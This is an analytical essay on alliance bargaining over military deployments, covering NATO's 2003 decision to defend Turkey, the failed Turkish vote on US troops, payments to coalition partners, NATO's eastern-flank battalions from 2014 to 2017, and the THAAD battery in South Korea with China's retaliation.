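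The committee also worked by consensus, so Germany or Belgium could still have blocked the plan. The change of forum removed only one of the three objectors, France, but it gave Germany an occasion to change its position, after which Belgium would have had to block the plan alone. FOI calls the move a face-saving compromise for Germany and Belgium. Gallis stresses the American role and reports that the move raised doubts about whether Washington was trying to get around the consensus principle. Both descriptions fit, because Belgium and Germany could say they had helped an ally without endorsing the war, and France could maintain its objection without leaving Turkey undefended.

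In 1992 the allies had made the opposite move, shifting a decision on enforcing the arms embargo against Yugoslavia from the committee to the Council because France wanted to take part. They kept decisions on later operations in the Council, including those on Kosovo. The 2003 move to the committee could exclude only France, and the allies can no longer repeat it, because France returned to the military structure in 2009 and NATO dissolved the committee a year later.

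American senators were considering whether to admit seven eastern European countries to NATO when the dispute broke out. At hearings in March 2003, several of them cited it, along with the conduct of the Kosovo war, as a reason to re-examine the consensus rule, and a few wanted to eliminate the rule. Colin Powell, the secretary of state, answered that no member, including the United States, would let NATO decide on defence commitments without that member's agreement. The Senate settled for a non-binding provision recommending that the president ask the Council to discuss the rule and a way of suspending members that no longer respected democracy, individual liberty and the rule of law. The president had up to 18 months to do so, which FOI takes as a sign that the Senate did not find these subjects very urgent.

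Some officials preferred a "committee of contributors", an idea borrowed from the European Union. Governments willing to carry out an operation would plan and run it themselves, and the Council would approve it and perhaps lend them NATO's aircraft and planning staff. This would have formalised what Greece did over Kosovo. Sceptics expected small members such as Belgium to insist on a decision by the whole Council, because every country helps pay for the shared aircraft.

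The Atlantic Council's *NATO Reform and Decision-Making* (2010) attributes the 2003 crisis to the breakdown of agreement on strategy between Europe and the United States rather than to NATO's procedures. This is largely convincing, since three governments would hardly have objected to air defences for Turkey if they had not opposed the war. Still, the deadlock ended while they disagreed about Iraq as much as before. Moving the decision to another forum was enough to settle a limited defensive measure that Germany already partly wanted, but it could not have brought NATO into the invasion.

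### The vote in Ankara

Two weeks after NATO agreed to protect Turkey, the Turkish parliament voted on what Washington wanted in return for a much larger sum. The Americans planned to send about 60,000 troops through Turkey, including the Fourth Infantry Division, to attack Iraq from the north. They also wanted to use Turkish ports and air bases. The political scientist Marina Henke (2019) lists what they offered:

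| Part of the offer | Value |
|---|---|
| Cash grant, or a loan instead | $4 billion, or a loan of $34 billion |
| Military aid | $2 billion |
| Oil from Turkey's allies in the region | $1 billion |
| Purchases of Turkish goods for American forces | $750 million |
| Improvements to Turkish bases | $250 million |

Washington would also have lifted its quotas on Turkish textiles and eased other trade rules. The loan carried interest of 6.25 percent, half of Turkey's market rate, so it would have saved Turkey about $2.1 billion a year over borrowing the full amount elsewhere. After two years, those savings would have exceeded the grant. The reported sums vary with the stage of the bargaining. MERIP's *Turkey's Dangerous Game* (2003) reports that Turkish ministers went to Washington to negotiate a package that included a $6 billion grant and $20 billion in loan guarantees.

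The Justice and Development Party (AKP), which had formed the government only in November, held about two thirds of the seats, and the government decided to cooperate. On 1 March 2003, 264 deputies voted for the motion, 250 voted against and 19 abstained. The motion needed 267 votes, a majority of the 533 deputies present, so it failed by three. Abstentions therefore had the same effect as votes against, whereas silence in the North Atlantic Council does not block a decision.

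*A Government Devoid of Strong Leadership* (2021) notes that parliament's refusal was exceptional, because the executive mainly conducts Turkish foreign policy. As its title indicates, the study attributes the refusal to weak government leadership. Dillard (2013), in *When Aid Fails*, blames American haste and a narrow focus on military needs, which left Turkish worries about the economy and sovereignty almost unanswered. He thinks a better-designed offer could have succeeded. A Washington Institute analysis argues that Turkey's governing AKP overestimated its ability to change American policy, partly because Washington kept extending its deadlines.

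Aid may also have mattered less to Turkey than sending its own troops into northern Iraq with the Americans. According to MERIP, Turkish officials said so repeatedly. Few Western commentators believed them at the time, because it sounded like a bargaining tactic, but Turkey demanded a role for its troops again in tense negotiations later in March, after the vote.

The margin was three votes, so any of these explanations could account for the result. The offer may have won over dozens of deputies and still fallen just short, so the vote doesn't show that it had no effect.

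The size of the request probably mattered as much as the size of the offer. In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States offered Turkey a package that included $8.3 billion in direct aid and $8 billion in military equipment, and Turkey cooperated. But the United States had mainly wanted Turkey to stop Iraqi oil exports through its territory and to allow the use of bases and airspace. In 2003 it wanted to march an army through the country. A host state takes part in a deployment by consenting to it, whereas Greece had been able to consent to the Kosovo war without taking part. Many Turks also saw the coming war as a bigger danger than Iraq, so the protection the deployment offered (p·L in the first section's inequality) was worth little to them, and the aid had to outweigh nearly the whole burden.

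Washington also offered the grant to the treasury, which helps a finance minister but not a deputy who has to answer to voters at the next election for supporting an unpopular war. In Putnam's terms, Washington had made the agreement more attractive to the government at Level I without winning the parliamentary majority it needed at Level II.

After the vote, the two governments negotiated a much smaller Turkish role. The United States agreed to lend $8.5 billion at the same interest rate in four instalments, and Turkey could turn the last two into a grant.

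### How far a dominant ally can buy consent

Henke, whose study is the source of the figures for the Turkish offer, looked for patterns in such payments across seven military coalitions, from the Korean War to the African Union's mission in Somalia. The study uses declassified archives and interviews. In each coalition, the state that cared most about the operation recruited the others and provided most of the money. Some of that state's payments covered the costs of taking part, such as transport and equipment. Others were unrelated favours, such as debt relief or a trade agreement.

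Colombia and South Africa both took American money for fighting in Korea, but their motives were very different, and only Colombia's government clearly shared Washington's view of the threat. Colombia's president was a passionate anticommunist who wanted to fight but could not afford to send ground troops. The United States gave him $500,000 a month, and Colombia sent more than 1,000 soldiers. South Africa already had forces in Korea when it threatened in 1951 to withdraw them unless it got new jets. It then paid $5,447 each for aircraft that usually cost $58,000.

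Paying for allied troops could cost the United States less than sending its own. Thailand received roughly $50 million a year for about 10,000 troops in Vietnam, or $5,000 per soldier, plus military equipment. An American soldier cost about $13,000 a year. Frederick Flott, an American diplomat in Saigon, said the allies "didn't quite see the urgency" that Washington saw in the war. Australia and New Zealand asked for no financial compensation.

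Yet Henke finds that the strongest state often bargains from a weak position. It has to ask for troops openly, which shows how much it wants them, while the other governments can hide the least they would accept. When Washington asked South Korea for troops for Iraq, the South Korean president first wanted a change in American policy on North Korea's nuclear programme, and largely got it. According to a summary in Henke, *Research and Publications*, Tony Blair won the largest American concessions on the Middle East peace process when British participation in the Iraq war was most uncertain.

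The study does not show how often payments succeed. Henke chose examples that illustrate the patterns particularly well, and nearly all come from coalitions that formed. Turkey is the prominent case of failure. Because both sides prefer to keep payments secret, Henke calls the conclusions about recent wars tentative. Even a documented payment may have gone to a government that would have joined anyway. The United States forgave $7.1 billion of Egypt's debt during the Gulf War, although Egypt was fairly easy to recruit.

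Other scholars had already disputed the importance of payments. Henke cites several, including Atsushi Tago and Daniel Baltrusaitis, who consider payments sporadic and rarely decisive. Another group, led by Andrew Bennett, has suggested that payments are disguised coercion. This second objection is hard to test because outsiders may be unable to distinguish a promise of new aid from a hint that existing aid might stop.

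Henke (2017), in *The Politics of Diplomacy*, takes a statistical approach. One part of it covers 41 American-led coalitions between 1990 and 2005 and counts each country's ties to the United States, meaning treaties and shared memberships of international organisations. With other factors held at their averages, the estimated chance of joining rises with the number of ties:

| Ties to the United States | Chance of joining at all | Chance of sending at least 100 troops |
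|---|---|---|
| 71 (average) | 15% | 3% |
| 129 | 25% | 6% |
| 188 | 37% | 11% |

Formal alliances did not make countries more likely to join. Henke argues that many different ties help American officials learn what a government wants and find something to offer in return for its support. The analysis measures the ties but not the payments. Countries that get on well with the United States may both sign more treaties with it and join more of its wars. Henke controls for trade, aid and similar voting at the United Nations, but these may not capture the whole relationship.

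Turkey refused despite its close ties with the United States. In a 2018 article, Henke argues that fractured relationships between negotiators can spread distrust and biased information, so that ties make failure more likely. This is a plausible explanation for Turkey's refusal. But if ties can help or harm, the theory predicts little unless analysts can tell damaged relationships from healthy ones before the talks begin.

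Payment may also affect what troops do after they arrive. In 2009 and 2010, the United States wanted another 6,000 to 7,000 allied troops for Afghanistan. Many governments were lukewarm, so it offered them funding it had previously used for partners in Iraq. Henke estimates that it spent $9.4 billion this way from 2010 to 2015, an average of about $85,000 per soldier per year. Pessimists argue that a paid government has a reason to collect the money and avoid risk, for instance by placing caveats on how its troops can be used. They add that the paying state can't watch every unit or easily punish a partner it needs. Optimists reply that soldiers compete for these well-paid postings and have good reason to perform.

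Payments cannot be the main cause of caveats, since Germany paid for its own deployment in Afghanistan and still kept most of its troops in the calmer north. But payments can tie a government's commitment to rewards that may not arrive. Poland led a multinational division in Iraq and received almost $1 billion for its expenses between 2003 and 2007. It also hoped for reconstruction contracts and visa-free travel to the United States, and reportedly lost interest in the mission when it got neither.

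## Troops on NATO's eastern flank, 2014 to 2017

In 1979 and again in 2003, the United States had trouble finding hosts for forces it wanted to deploy. After Russia seized Crimea from Ukraine in March 2014 and began supporting separatists in eastern Ukraine, Poland and the Baltic states (Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania) wanted to host allied troops permanently. This time, most of the doubtful governments were ones that would have to send the troops.

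The allies settled the deployment over two summits. In Wales in September 2014, they agreed on more exercises and a faster reaction force. In Warsaw in July 2016, they agreed to keep one multinational battalion each in Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, with rotating troops.

### Three views of the danger

The eastern members saw Russia as a permanent threat, whatever happened in Ukraine. *NATO's Eastern Flank and Its Future Relationship With Russia* (Dempsey, 2017), a paper written with NATO's support, reports that Germany, France and Italy were not convinced that Russia would attack a Baltic state. They thought that Article 5, the treaty's mutual defence clause, would deter Moscow. The United States, Britain and the central European members replied that Article 5 would deter Moscow only if it was backed by forces, plans and a presence.

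Governments also disagreed about NATO's promise in the NATO-Russia Founding Act of 1997 to rely on its ability to reinforce its new members rather than on "additional permanent stationing of substantial combat forces". The act did not define "substantial" or "permanent". It tied the promise to the "current and foreseeable security environment" and expected similar restraint from Russia, so critics could argue that the promise no longer applied. Germany wanted to keep both the act and the NATO-Russia Council, where allied ambassadors met Russia's representative. Chancellor Angela Merkel had earlier opposed placing NATO troops in the region because it might strain relations with Moscow.

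Italy, Spain, Portugal and Greece put terrorism and migration first, and many southern governments thought NATO had already done enough in the east. The Congressional Research Service's *NATO’s Warsaw Summit* reports that some analysts and eastern governments worried that allies focused on the south might go easier on Russia over Ukraine to win its cooperation in Syria. Allied officials denied this. Mattelaer (2016), in *The NATO Warsaw Summit*, called the quarrel between east and south "politically poisonous" because it made the most vulnerable members fear abandonment.

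### The measures of 2014

NATO's *Wales Summit Declaration* (2014) set out a Readiness Action Plan, in which the allies promised a continuous presence of air, land and sea forces in the east, but only "on a rotational basis". They also created a "spearhead" force of about 5,000 ground troops that could deploy within a few days. It was part of a larger response force, which they expanded in 2015 from about 13,000 troops to 40,000. These troops stayed in their home countries. NATO also set up small offices in six eastern countries, with about 40 staff each, to help reinforcements arrive.

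Konda's *The Goals and Tactics of the 'Lesser' Allies* explains why the newer members thought this was too little. The spearhead force also had to respond to crises outside NATO territory, so an eastern government could not be sure it would be available. Even if it was, missiles in Kaliningrad, a Russian enclave between Poland and Lithuania, might keep it from arriving in time.

The declaration already contained most of the wording the allies would need two years later. Besides the terms on rotation, it described the plan as a response to threats from the south as well as from Russia, and it said political channels to Moscow remained open, although NATO had suspended practical cooperation. The allies' main remaining dispute was over how many troops would be in the east on an ordinary day.

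### The RAND war game

In February 2016 RAND, an American research organisation, published Shlapak and Johnson's *Reinforcing Deterrence on NATO's Eastern Flank*, an alarming assessment of what would happen if Russia invaded, given the forces then in place. The paper describes a series of tabletop games that RAND ran between summer 2014 and spring 2015. RAND analysts and officers and civilians from the American armed forces and a NATO naval command played both sides. They moved battalions and air squadrons across a map of hexagons ten kilometres wide, and used combat tables based partly on separate modelling to decide the fighting.

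The scenario gave NATO about a week's warning, enough to fly in light infantry but no tanks. Russia attacked with between 22 and 27 battalions (totals in the study differ), all of them motorised or armoured. NATO had 12 battalions to Russia's 22 in the study's comparison, and seven of the 12 were light Estonian and Latvian units. NATO's aircraft inflicted losses, but they also had to fight Russian air defences, and no heavy ground force slowed the attackers. In every game the Russians reached the outskirts of Riga, Tallinn or both within 36 to 60 hours.

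NATO would then have had to choose between a bloody counter-offensive, a nuclear threat that Moscow might not believe, and accepting the loss, at least for a time. Shlapak and Johnson found that about seven brigades, three of them heavily armoured, could prevent such a quick defeat, though not hold the region indefinitely. They estimated that three additional American armoured brigades would cost about $2.7 billion a year to run. Buying all the equipment new would cost up to $13 billion, but the US Army already owned much of what was needed.

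The players assumed that Poland's army would stay home to guard its own territory, and they left out nuclear weapons. More importantly, the game tested how quickly a Russian invasion would succeed, not how likely Russia was to attempt one. In terms of the first section's inequality, it gave the allies a large estimate of L, the loss that a deployment might prevent, but little information about p, the probability of the threat. A German minister could therefore accept all of RAND's figures and still think the brigades unnecessary.

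*In Defense of a Wargame* (Mueller, Shlapak and colleagues, 2016) lists the three main objections the analysts had met. Critics said that Russia's attacks on Georgia and Ukraine gave no reason to expect one on NATO, that a stronger defence could provoke the war it was meant to prevent, and that small incursions were a harder problem than an invasion. The first two resemble the doubts in Berlin and Paris. Critics who raised the third accepted that the Baltic states were in danger, but their objection implies that tanks might not be what those states most needed.

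### What the allies agreed in Warsaw

The allies settled on four battalion-sized groups of about 800 to 1,200 troops each, under the name "enhanced forward presence". Each group had a lead country that supplied most of its soldiers. *Enhancing NATO's Forward Presence* (Deni, 2017) listed the contributors below as the units began to arrive in April 2017.

| Host state | Lead state | Other contributors |
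|---|---|---|
| Estonia | Britain | Denmark, France |
| Latvia | Canada | Albania, Italy, Poland, Slovenia, Spain |
| Lithuania | Germany | Belgium, Croatia, France, Luxembourg, Netherlands, Norway |
| Poland | United States | Britain, Romania |

By that summer the four groups had 4,530 troops. Romania also agreed to host a multinational brigade near the Black Sea, with a large Bulgarian contribution.

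Rotation allowed the allies to keep foreign troops in the east continuously and still say they were respecting the Founding Act. Dempsey writes that Germany, France and like-minded governments won the argument over rotation against the United States, Britain and the central Europeans. The Congressional Research Service, however, lists the United States among the states that resisted permanent stationing. Both accounts would be correct if Washington wanted more troops in the east but didn't want to break the act openly. Moving soldiers and equipment for each rotation was expensive, and units from different countries had less time to learn to work together.

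A force of under 5,000 was too small to attack Russia, which answered part of the worry about provocation. Its value was that Russian troops who invaded a Baltic state would have to fight soldiers from several allies, including two nuclear powers, and those allies would then find it hard to stay out of the war. Military writers call such a force a tripwire. Deni counted sixteen of the 28 members in the four groups, although his own list names seventeen. He also saw a military drawback in mixing nationalities, which NATO had usually avoided in units smaller than a brigade because differences in language, equipment and command make them less effective.

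As in 1979, the allies combined the deployment with an offer of talks. The NATO-Russia Council had resumed meeting in April 2016 after a break of about two years, and met again on 13 July, four days after the summit. The meetings achieved very little. Russia said the deployment violated the Founding Act, built up its forces in Kaliningrad, and held a large exercise in Belarus in September 2017. Yet Dempsey, who considered the council and the act outdated, warned that scrapping the council would weaken the deployment's support in Germany and other countries with a softer approach to Russia. The talks were thus more useful for keeping the support of doubtful allies than for changing Russian behaviour.

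Southern governments got what officials called a "360-degree" approach, in which NATO would deal with threats from every direction. Mattelaer had recommended this before the summit. He expected a threat from the east to be sudden and massive and one from the south to be weaker but longer lasting, so members could prepare different forces for each. He also thought that only a package deal could reconcile the competing demands for money and troops.

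The southern part of the package required fairly few resources. NATO expanded its training of Iraqi forces, offered surveillance aircraft to the coalition fighting Islamic State, and planned a naval mission of three ships and two submarines in the central Mediterranean. It was hard for the southern members to object that this was too little, because they didn't agree on what they wanted from NATO. France generally opposed a larger NATO role in the region, and several governments thought terrorism and migration were matters for the European Union. Italy and Spain still contributed to the eastern deployment by sending soldiers to Latvia.

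### Germany's path to Lithuania

Germany led the group in Lithuania, where it had more than 450 soldiers in 2017, although some of its critics had expected it to block the deployment. Dempsey calls Germany's role a huge political and emotional step for both countries, given Nazi atrocities in Lithuania during the Second World War.

Germany moved gradually. Its soldiers had been in the Baltic states since summer 2014 as part of NATO's reassurance measures, and at the Wales summit it offered to take turns leading the new spearhead force. Merkel governed in coalition with the Social Democrats, many of whom still believed in reaching out to Moscow. In June 2016 her foreign minister, the Social Democrat Frank-Walter Steinmeier, compared an exercise in Poland to "saber-rattling and war cries". Defence minister Ursula von der Leyen, a Christian Democrat, supported the deployment but had already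 signalled that the troops would have to rotate.

On 7 July Merkel told the Bundestag that NATO had to move "from reassurance to deterrence", but she also defended diplomacy through the NATO-Russia Council. The Bundestag voted down a Green resolution that supported more air patrols over the Baltic but opposed a continuous stationing of troops. After the summit, ECFR's *Passing the buck* (2016) found the Greens fairly satisfied with the result, the Social Democrats split, and the parties on the far left and far right hostile. The government had told the public little about its role in Lithuania, which probably helped it avoid an argument before the 2017 election, much as silence in the North Atlantic Council helps a minister at home.

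Ischebeck-Baum concludes in *Goals and Tactics of European Allies* that Germany achieved its goals in Warsaw. But the study takes many of those goals from a German policy paper that had itself drawn on NATO's strategy, so achieving them is weak evidence of German success. Better evidence is that Germany asked the eastern members for one real concession, that the troops not be permanent, and received it. Steinmeier also claimed credit for the commitment to use the NATO-Russia Council and for a statement that NATO's missile defences were not directed at Russia.

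Ischebeck-Baum explains German caution partly by energy, since Russia supplied about 40 percent of the country's gas. But Germany still led a battalion and supported sanctions, so its dependence on Russian gas could at most help explain the terms on which it agreed, and the Social Democrats' views may explain those just as well. According to the study, Germany agreed because it wanted to deter Russia and to be seen as loyal by stronger allies and as a leader by weaker ones. The lead role probably also made Germany's condition that troops rotate easier to accept, since a government that was sending troops to Lithuania could ask for this without seeming to abandon the Lithuanians.

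### How the eastern members bargained

Konda's study, the introduction to a project on the summit, collects seven tactics for weaker allies from earlier research. They can:

- prove their loyalty
- appeal to the alliance's purpose
- threaten to withhold support
- threaten to collapse or change sides
- warn that a refusal will damage the leading ally's credibility
- insist on consultation
- form a coalition

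The eastern members could press their case better by showing loyalty and acting together than by making threats. A threat to refuse bases had given Italy leverage over nuclear weapons in the 1960s, but it was useless to governments that were asking for troops. A threat from Warsaw or Tallinn to move closer to Moscow would not have been believable. Poland, Latvia and Lithuania raised their defence budgets sharply, and Poland sent soldiers to Latvia while Romania sent some to Poland. In November 2015 nine eastern members met in Bucharest and began to coordinate their positions. They could also appeal to a promise by the United States, the leading ally. President Barack Obama had said in Tallinn in 2014 that defending the Baltic capitals was as important as defending Berlin, Paris and London, so his credibility was at stake.

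It is hard to know how much any of this changed the outcome, because Obama was already pushing for a stronger presence in the east. Ischebeck-Baum thinks the eastern members had little power over Germany, since they needed its support for almost anything they wanted from NATO. Domestic politics could also undermine their case. Poland's Law and Justice party won the election of October 2015, and ECFR reports that many in Berlin thought it campaigned more against Germany than against Russia. They took this as a sign that Warsaw did not feel very threatened, and asked why they should defend an unpopular policy of deterrence on its behalf.

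The United States provided some of the protection for eastern members that the NATO agreement lacked. The Obama administration proposed quadrupling its fund for reinforcing Europe and planned to rotate an armoured brigade through the region from early 2017. American tanks reached Poland that January. Washington could do this without reopening the compromise because it did not need the other allies to agree on a larger NATO force.

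### Whether the compromise made the force too weak

The agreement depended on vague words. "Continuous" satisfied the governments that wanted troops to stay, and "rotational" satisfied those that did not want them to be permanent. The "360-degree" label let each member say that NATO was addressing its main worry. The political scientist Christelle Calmels argues that the label was a sign of cohesion rather than irreconcilable differences, and credits NATO's decision-making process, which encouraged members to look for common ground. She also finds that NATO clearly shifted back towards the east when it later put the concept into practice. Southern members had therefore accepted a priority they did not fully share, in return for wording that NATO followed only loosely.

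Critics of the deployment thought the allies had reached agreement by accepting a weaker defence. The four battalions were a far smaller force than the seven brigades RAND had proposed. The gap was somewhat smaller than that, because Shlapak and Johnson expected several light brigades to fly in during a week of warning. But the three armoured brigades had to be ready at the start, and RAND's proposal listed rotation as one possible way to provide them. So rotating troops instead of basing them permanently did not by itself make the force weak. Its small size and lack of heavy armour did more to limit its ability to stop an invasion. Rotation was a greater concern for governments that feared their allies would one day go home.

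A small calculation, with invented numbers, shows what the two sides were arguing about. Let G be what Russia gains from an attack if NATO does not respond as a whole, W what it loses if NATO does, and r the probability that Moscow assigns to such a response. An attack is worth

(1 − r)·G − r·W

Suppose that W is always 40.

| Situation | G | r | Value of the attack to Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion, no allied troops in place | 10 | 0.15 | +2.5 |
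| Invasion, multinational battalions | 10 | 0.50 | −15.0 |
| Invasion, seven brigades, same doubt about a response | 3 | 0.15 | −3.5 |
| Small attack that avoids the battalions | 2 | 0.03 | +0.7 |

The battalions deter an invasion by raising r, because Moscow expects allies to fight once their soldiers have been killed. The brigades deter it by reducing G, since Russia could no longer take a capital in three days. The brigades would work even if Moscow doubted that NATO would fight, though allied brigades would in practice raise r as well. A government that trusted Article 5 could reasonably think the battalions were enough, while one that feared abandonment had good reason to want the brigades.

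The case in the last row involves neither allied casualties nor a defended capital. Deni thought that unattributable cyberattacks, disinformation and attempts to stir up Russian-speaking minorities were far more likely than an invasion, and that the battalions would need to work closely with local officials to counter them. Russia has not invaded a NATO member since 2017, but this does not prove that the tripwire worked, because the Germans and French may have been right that Russia never intended to invade. The drones and aircraft that entered Polish and Estonian airspace in 2025 are closer to the actions that neither force was designed to prevent.

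The vague wording probably produced the agreement, and a demand for seven permanent brigades would very likely have failed under the consensus rule. But the wording was not the only reason the force was weak. Several governments did not think a stronger one was necessary, and clearer language would have exposed that disagreement without strengthening the force.

### Larger forces after 2022

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 changed more estimates of the threat than RAND's war game had. In March, NATO leaders approved four more battlegroups, in Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania and Slovakia. In Madrid in June, they agreed to enlarge the groups to brigades "where and when required". The phrase was another compromise, because it left each host and lead state to work out how many troops would actually be present. The leaders did not formally renounce the Founding Act, but it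 no longer limited their deployments as it had in 2016.

Germany went further than most allies. In 2023 it offered to station a brigade permanently in Lithuania, which it had refused to do in 2016, and it formally set up the unit in 2025. The brigade was still growing in 2026 and is planned to have about 5,000 soldiers and civilians by the end of 2027, more than the four original groups combined. NATO also plans to add AI-assisted drones along the eastern flank.

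Most American forces in the region continued to serve on rotation. Dempsey warned in 2017 that rotating deployments were too easy to dismantle. In October 2025 the United States announced that it would bring home a brigade with troops in Romania and neighbouring countries and would not replace it.

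## An American missile defence battery in South Korea, 2016 and 2017

On 8 July 2016, the United States and South Korea announced that they would station an American missile defence battery in South Korea. Only two governments had to agree, so no third ally could block the decision or share the burden. In 1979 NATO had spread its new missiles over five countries, but South Korea was the only host for this battery, and China, its largest trading partner, punished South Korea for more than a year.

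### The battery and its radar

Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD) is an American system that shoots down ballistic missiles late in their flight. A battery has a radar, a fire control unit and six launchers with eight interceptors each, according to The Dong-Ilbo's *U.S. moves THAAD missiles from South Korea to Mideast* (2026). THAAD covers altitudes between 40 and 150 kilometres, above the reach of the Patriot missiles already in South Korea.

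North Korea tested a nuclear device in January 2016 and launched a long-range rocket on 7 February. That day the allies opened formal consultations on the THAAD missile defence system, which the American commander in Korea, General Curtis Scaparrotti, had recommended (U.S. Forces Korea, *ROK-U.S. Joint Announcement*, 2016). In July they said the deployment was meant to protect South Korea's people and the alliance's forces. They also promised that the system "would not be directed towards any third party nations" (U.S. Forces Korea, *ROK & U.S. Joint Statement*, 2016).

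China did not believe this. Its main worry was the radar, according to Swaine (2017), a survey of Chinese official and expert opinion. Most Chinese observers accepted that THAAD might give South Korea limited protection, but thought its real purpose was to weaken China's nuclear deterrent. The political scientist Chung Jae Ho explains the technical dispute in *South Korea's Strategic Approach to China (or Lack of It)* (2018). Chinese officials hinted that the radar could watch Chinese intercontinental missiles from behind as they flew out of the country's northeast. Seoul replied that the operators could set the radar's range and direction so that it didn't cover that region. Beijing pointed out that South Korea had no direct access to the radar. This was a good answer, whatever the merits of China's other arguments, because Seoul was giving assurances about equipment that only its ally controlled.

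South Koreans also had doubts about the deployment. A map in *South Korea's China policy* (2020) shows that the site the allies chose, in the southeastern county of Seongju, was too far south for the battery to protect the Seoul area. Many people were unsure whether the system was meant to protect them or the American troops. China Daily (2016) reported that civic groups expected it to start an arms race and raise tensions in the region. China also accounted for about a fifth of South Korea's trade, while South Korea accounted for 7 percent of China's. A voter in Seoul could therefore take North Korea's missiles seriously and still conclude that the battery's risks outweighed the protection it offered.

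### From denial to announcement

From mid-2014 until early 2016, President Park Geun-hye's government insisted that there had been no American request for THAAD, no consultation and no decision. Chung calls this position the "three noes", a name South Koreans later gave to a different set of statements. China regarded it as a lie, because the two allies were discussing the system, and it made the Americans trust Seoul less. Seoul also lost nearly two years in which it could have prepared Beijing, or its own public, for the deployment.

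Park stalled because she had spent three years courting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and had attended a military parade in Beijing in September 2015 despite American reservations. In NATO, a government in her position might have stayed silent and let the others decide. South Korea was the only host, so the closest her government could come to this was to deny that there was anything to decide.

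Very few people took part in the decision. According to Chung, national security chief Kim Kwan-jin and his subordinates in the defence ministry controlled the whole process and apparently shut out most of the foreign ministry. On the morning of the announcement, the defence minister was still denying the decision in parliament, and the foreign minister was at a department store. Three days later, the foreign minister told parliament that the decision was a matter of "self-defense" (The Korea Times' *THAAD deployment decided as part of 'self-defense' efforts* (2016)).

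Chung thinks Park should have announced conditions instead. South Korea could have said that it would accept THAAD if North Korea carried out a fifth nuclear test, or if nobody could freeze its programme by the end of 2016. Ruud Lubbers had similarly tied Dutch missiles to the number of SS-20s. Such conditions would have given China a reason to restrain Pyongyang, and would have delayed South Korea very little, since the fifth test came that September. They might not have softened China's reaction much, however, because Beijing objected to the radar whatever North Korea did.

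### What China's retaliation cost

China never announced sanctions, and its officials blamed the disruption on public anger. The Asan Forum's *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* sorts the reported cases by how strongly the evidence points to the central government. It finds strong evidence only for those targeting the Lotte conglomerate, tourism and, at times, entertainment.

Lotte signed a land swap in late February 2017, giving up a golf course for the battery's site. By the first week of March, Chinese officials had closed 23 of its supermarkets in China, mostly for alleged fire safety violations, and by August they had closed 74 of 112. Lotte lost an estimated $1.78 billion that year and later pulled its supermarkets out of China. Chinese tourism officials verbally told travel agencies to cancel group tours to South Korea after 15 March, and Chinese arrivals fell by 48.3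 percent in 2017. China also stopped approving new South Korean television programmes, films and video games.

The evidence is weaker for other industries. South Korean electric car batteries received no Chinese subsidies during the dispute, but they had received none before it either. Chinese consumers boycotted Hyundai and Kia, which were already struggling against cheaper local rivals. Hyundai's Beijing company sold 1,142,107 vehicles in 2016, 785,006 in 2017 and hardly more in 2018, according to Asia Times. The boycott ended in 2017, so it cannot fully explain why sales stayed low.

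Estimates of the total damage vary widely. AsiaNews' *Beijing retaliates against South Korea's economy over THAAD* collected three forecasts. Customs Today's *South Korea, China to be affected by THAAD fallout* reported a forecast from the Hyundai Research Institute, and China Daily's *THAAD may lead to $7.5b economic loss in 2017* (2017) reported the central bank's. The Korea Times' *Damage from China's ban on South Korean tours estimated at 7.5 tln won* gave a later figure, from parliament's budget office, for tourism alone.

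| Estimate by | What it covers | Loss to South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of Korea | Forecast for 2017 | Growth 0.2 percent lower, 25,000 fewer jobs |
| NH Investment & Securities | Forecast, if consumer exports to China and Chinese tourism each fell by a fifth | 0.25 points of growth |
| Credit Suisse | Forecast | $7.3 billion, or 0.53 percent of GDP |
| Hyundai Research Institute | Forecast for 2017 | $7.5 billion, or 0.5 percent of GDP |
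| IBK Economic Research Institute | Forecast, worst case | $14.7 billion, or 1.07 points of growth |
| National Assembly Budget Office | Tourism and accommodation, January to September | $6.8 billion |
| Hyundai Research Institute | Revenue lost across the economy through fewer Chinese tourists | $15.6 billion |

The last figure, which the Asan Forum cites, is twice the same institute's forecast for the total damage. Part of the gap may come from counting lost revenue rather than lost output. Lost revenue is larger, because a duty-free shop that sells less also buys less. The forecasters also could not have known that trade would boom. South Korean exports to China rose by almost 15 percent in 2017, and exports of semiconductors, which China did not restrict because its own factories needed them, more than doubled.

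South Korea as a whole suffered moderately, while a few industries suffered badly. Punishing South Korea cost China little. The Hyundai Research Institute put China's losses at 0.01 percent of its output, a fiftieth of South Korea's share. China punished South Korean firms even though the United States owned and operated the battery.

### Moon's suspension and reversal

Parliament impeached Park in December 2016 over a corruption scandal, and the Constitutional Court removed her on 10 March 2017. Stars and Stripes (2026), the American military newspaper, dates the battery's installation to March, while CSDS (2023), a policy brief from a Brussels research centre, dates the start of deployment to April. Either way, two launchers were in place before the presidential election of 9 May.

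Moon Jae-in, who won the election, wanted to repair relations with China and open talks with North Korea. His envoys to Beijing criticised Park's decision. They reportedly said that the deployment would go no further for now, that it needed due process, including parliament's endorsement, and that the battery might be withdrawn once the North Korean threat ended. But at the end of June, Moon agreed with President Trump that deploying THAAD was a joint alliance decision, which both governments would respect.

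Moon's compromise was to keep the two launchers running and hold back the other four. In late July his government announced a full environmental assessment of the site, which could take 15 months. This let him delay without refusing Washington or making promises to Beijing. Less than a day later, close to midnight, North Korea tested an intercontinental missile. About two hours after the test, Moon's security council decided to deploy the remaining launchers as soon as possible, though only "temporarily", until the assessment was complete. They were in place by September.

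In the first section's inequality, China had raised C, the burden of hosting, and North Korea had now raised p, the probability of the threat. Nobody had offered Moon a better package. Public opinion had also shifted. Chung cites a poll from around that time that found 57 percent in favour of the deployment and 27 percent against. Moon also had more to lose by refusing than Park would have had in 2016, because the deployment was already under way.

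### The "three noes"

The battery was complete, but Moon still wanted the retaliation to end. On 30 October 2017 his foreign minister, Kang Kyung-wha, answered a question in parliament from a deputy who had led one of the delegations to Beijing. She said South Korea was not considering any additional THAAD deployment, would not join the American missile defence network, and would not let its security cooperation with the United States and Japan become a military alliance. The same day, a Chinese spokeswoman welcomed "these three aspects of the ROK pledges", according to China Daily's *China values ROK pledges on THAAD deployment* (2017).

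On 31 October the two foreign ministries published an unsigned text on their websites. In Chung's translation, China expressed its concerns about missile defence, more THAAD batteries and three-way military cooperation, and South Korea "once again stated her previously and publicly announced position". Both sides agreed to return exchanges to normal. The text did not spell out the three noes.

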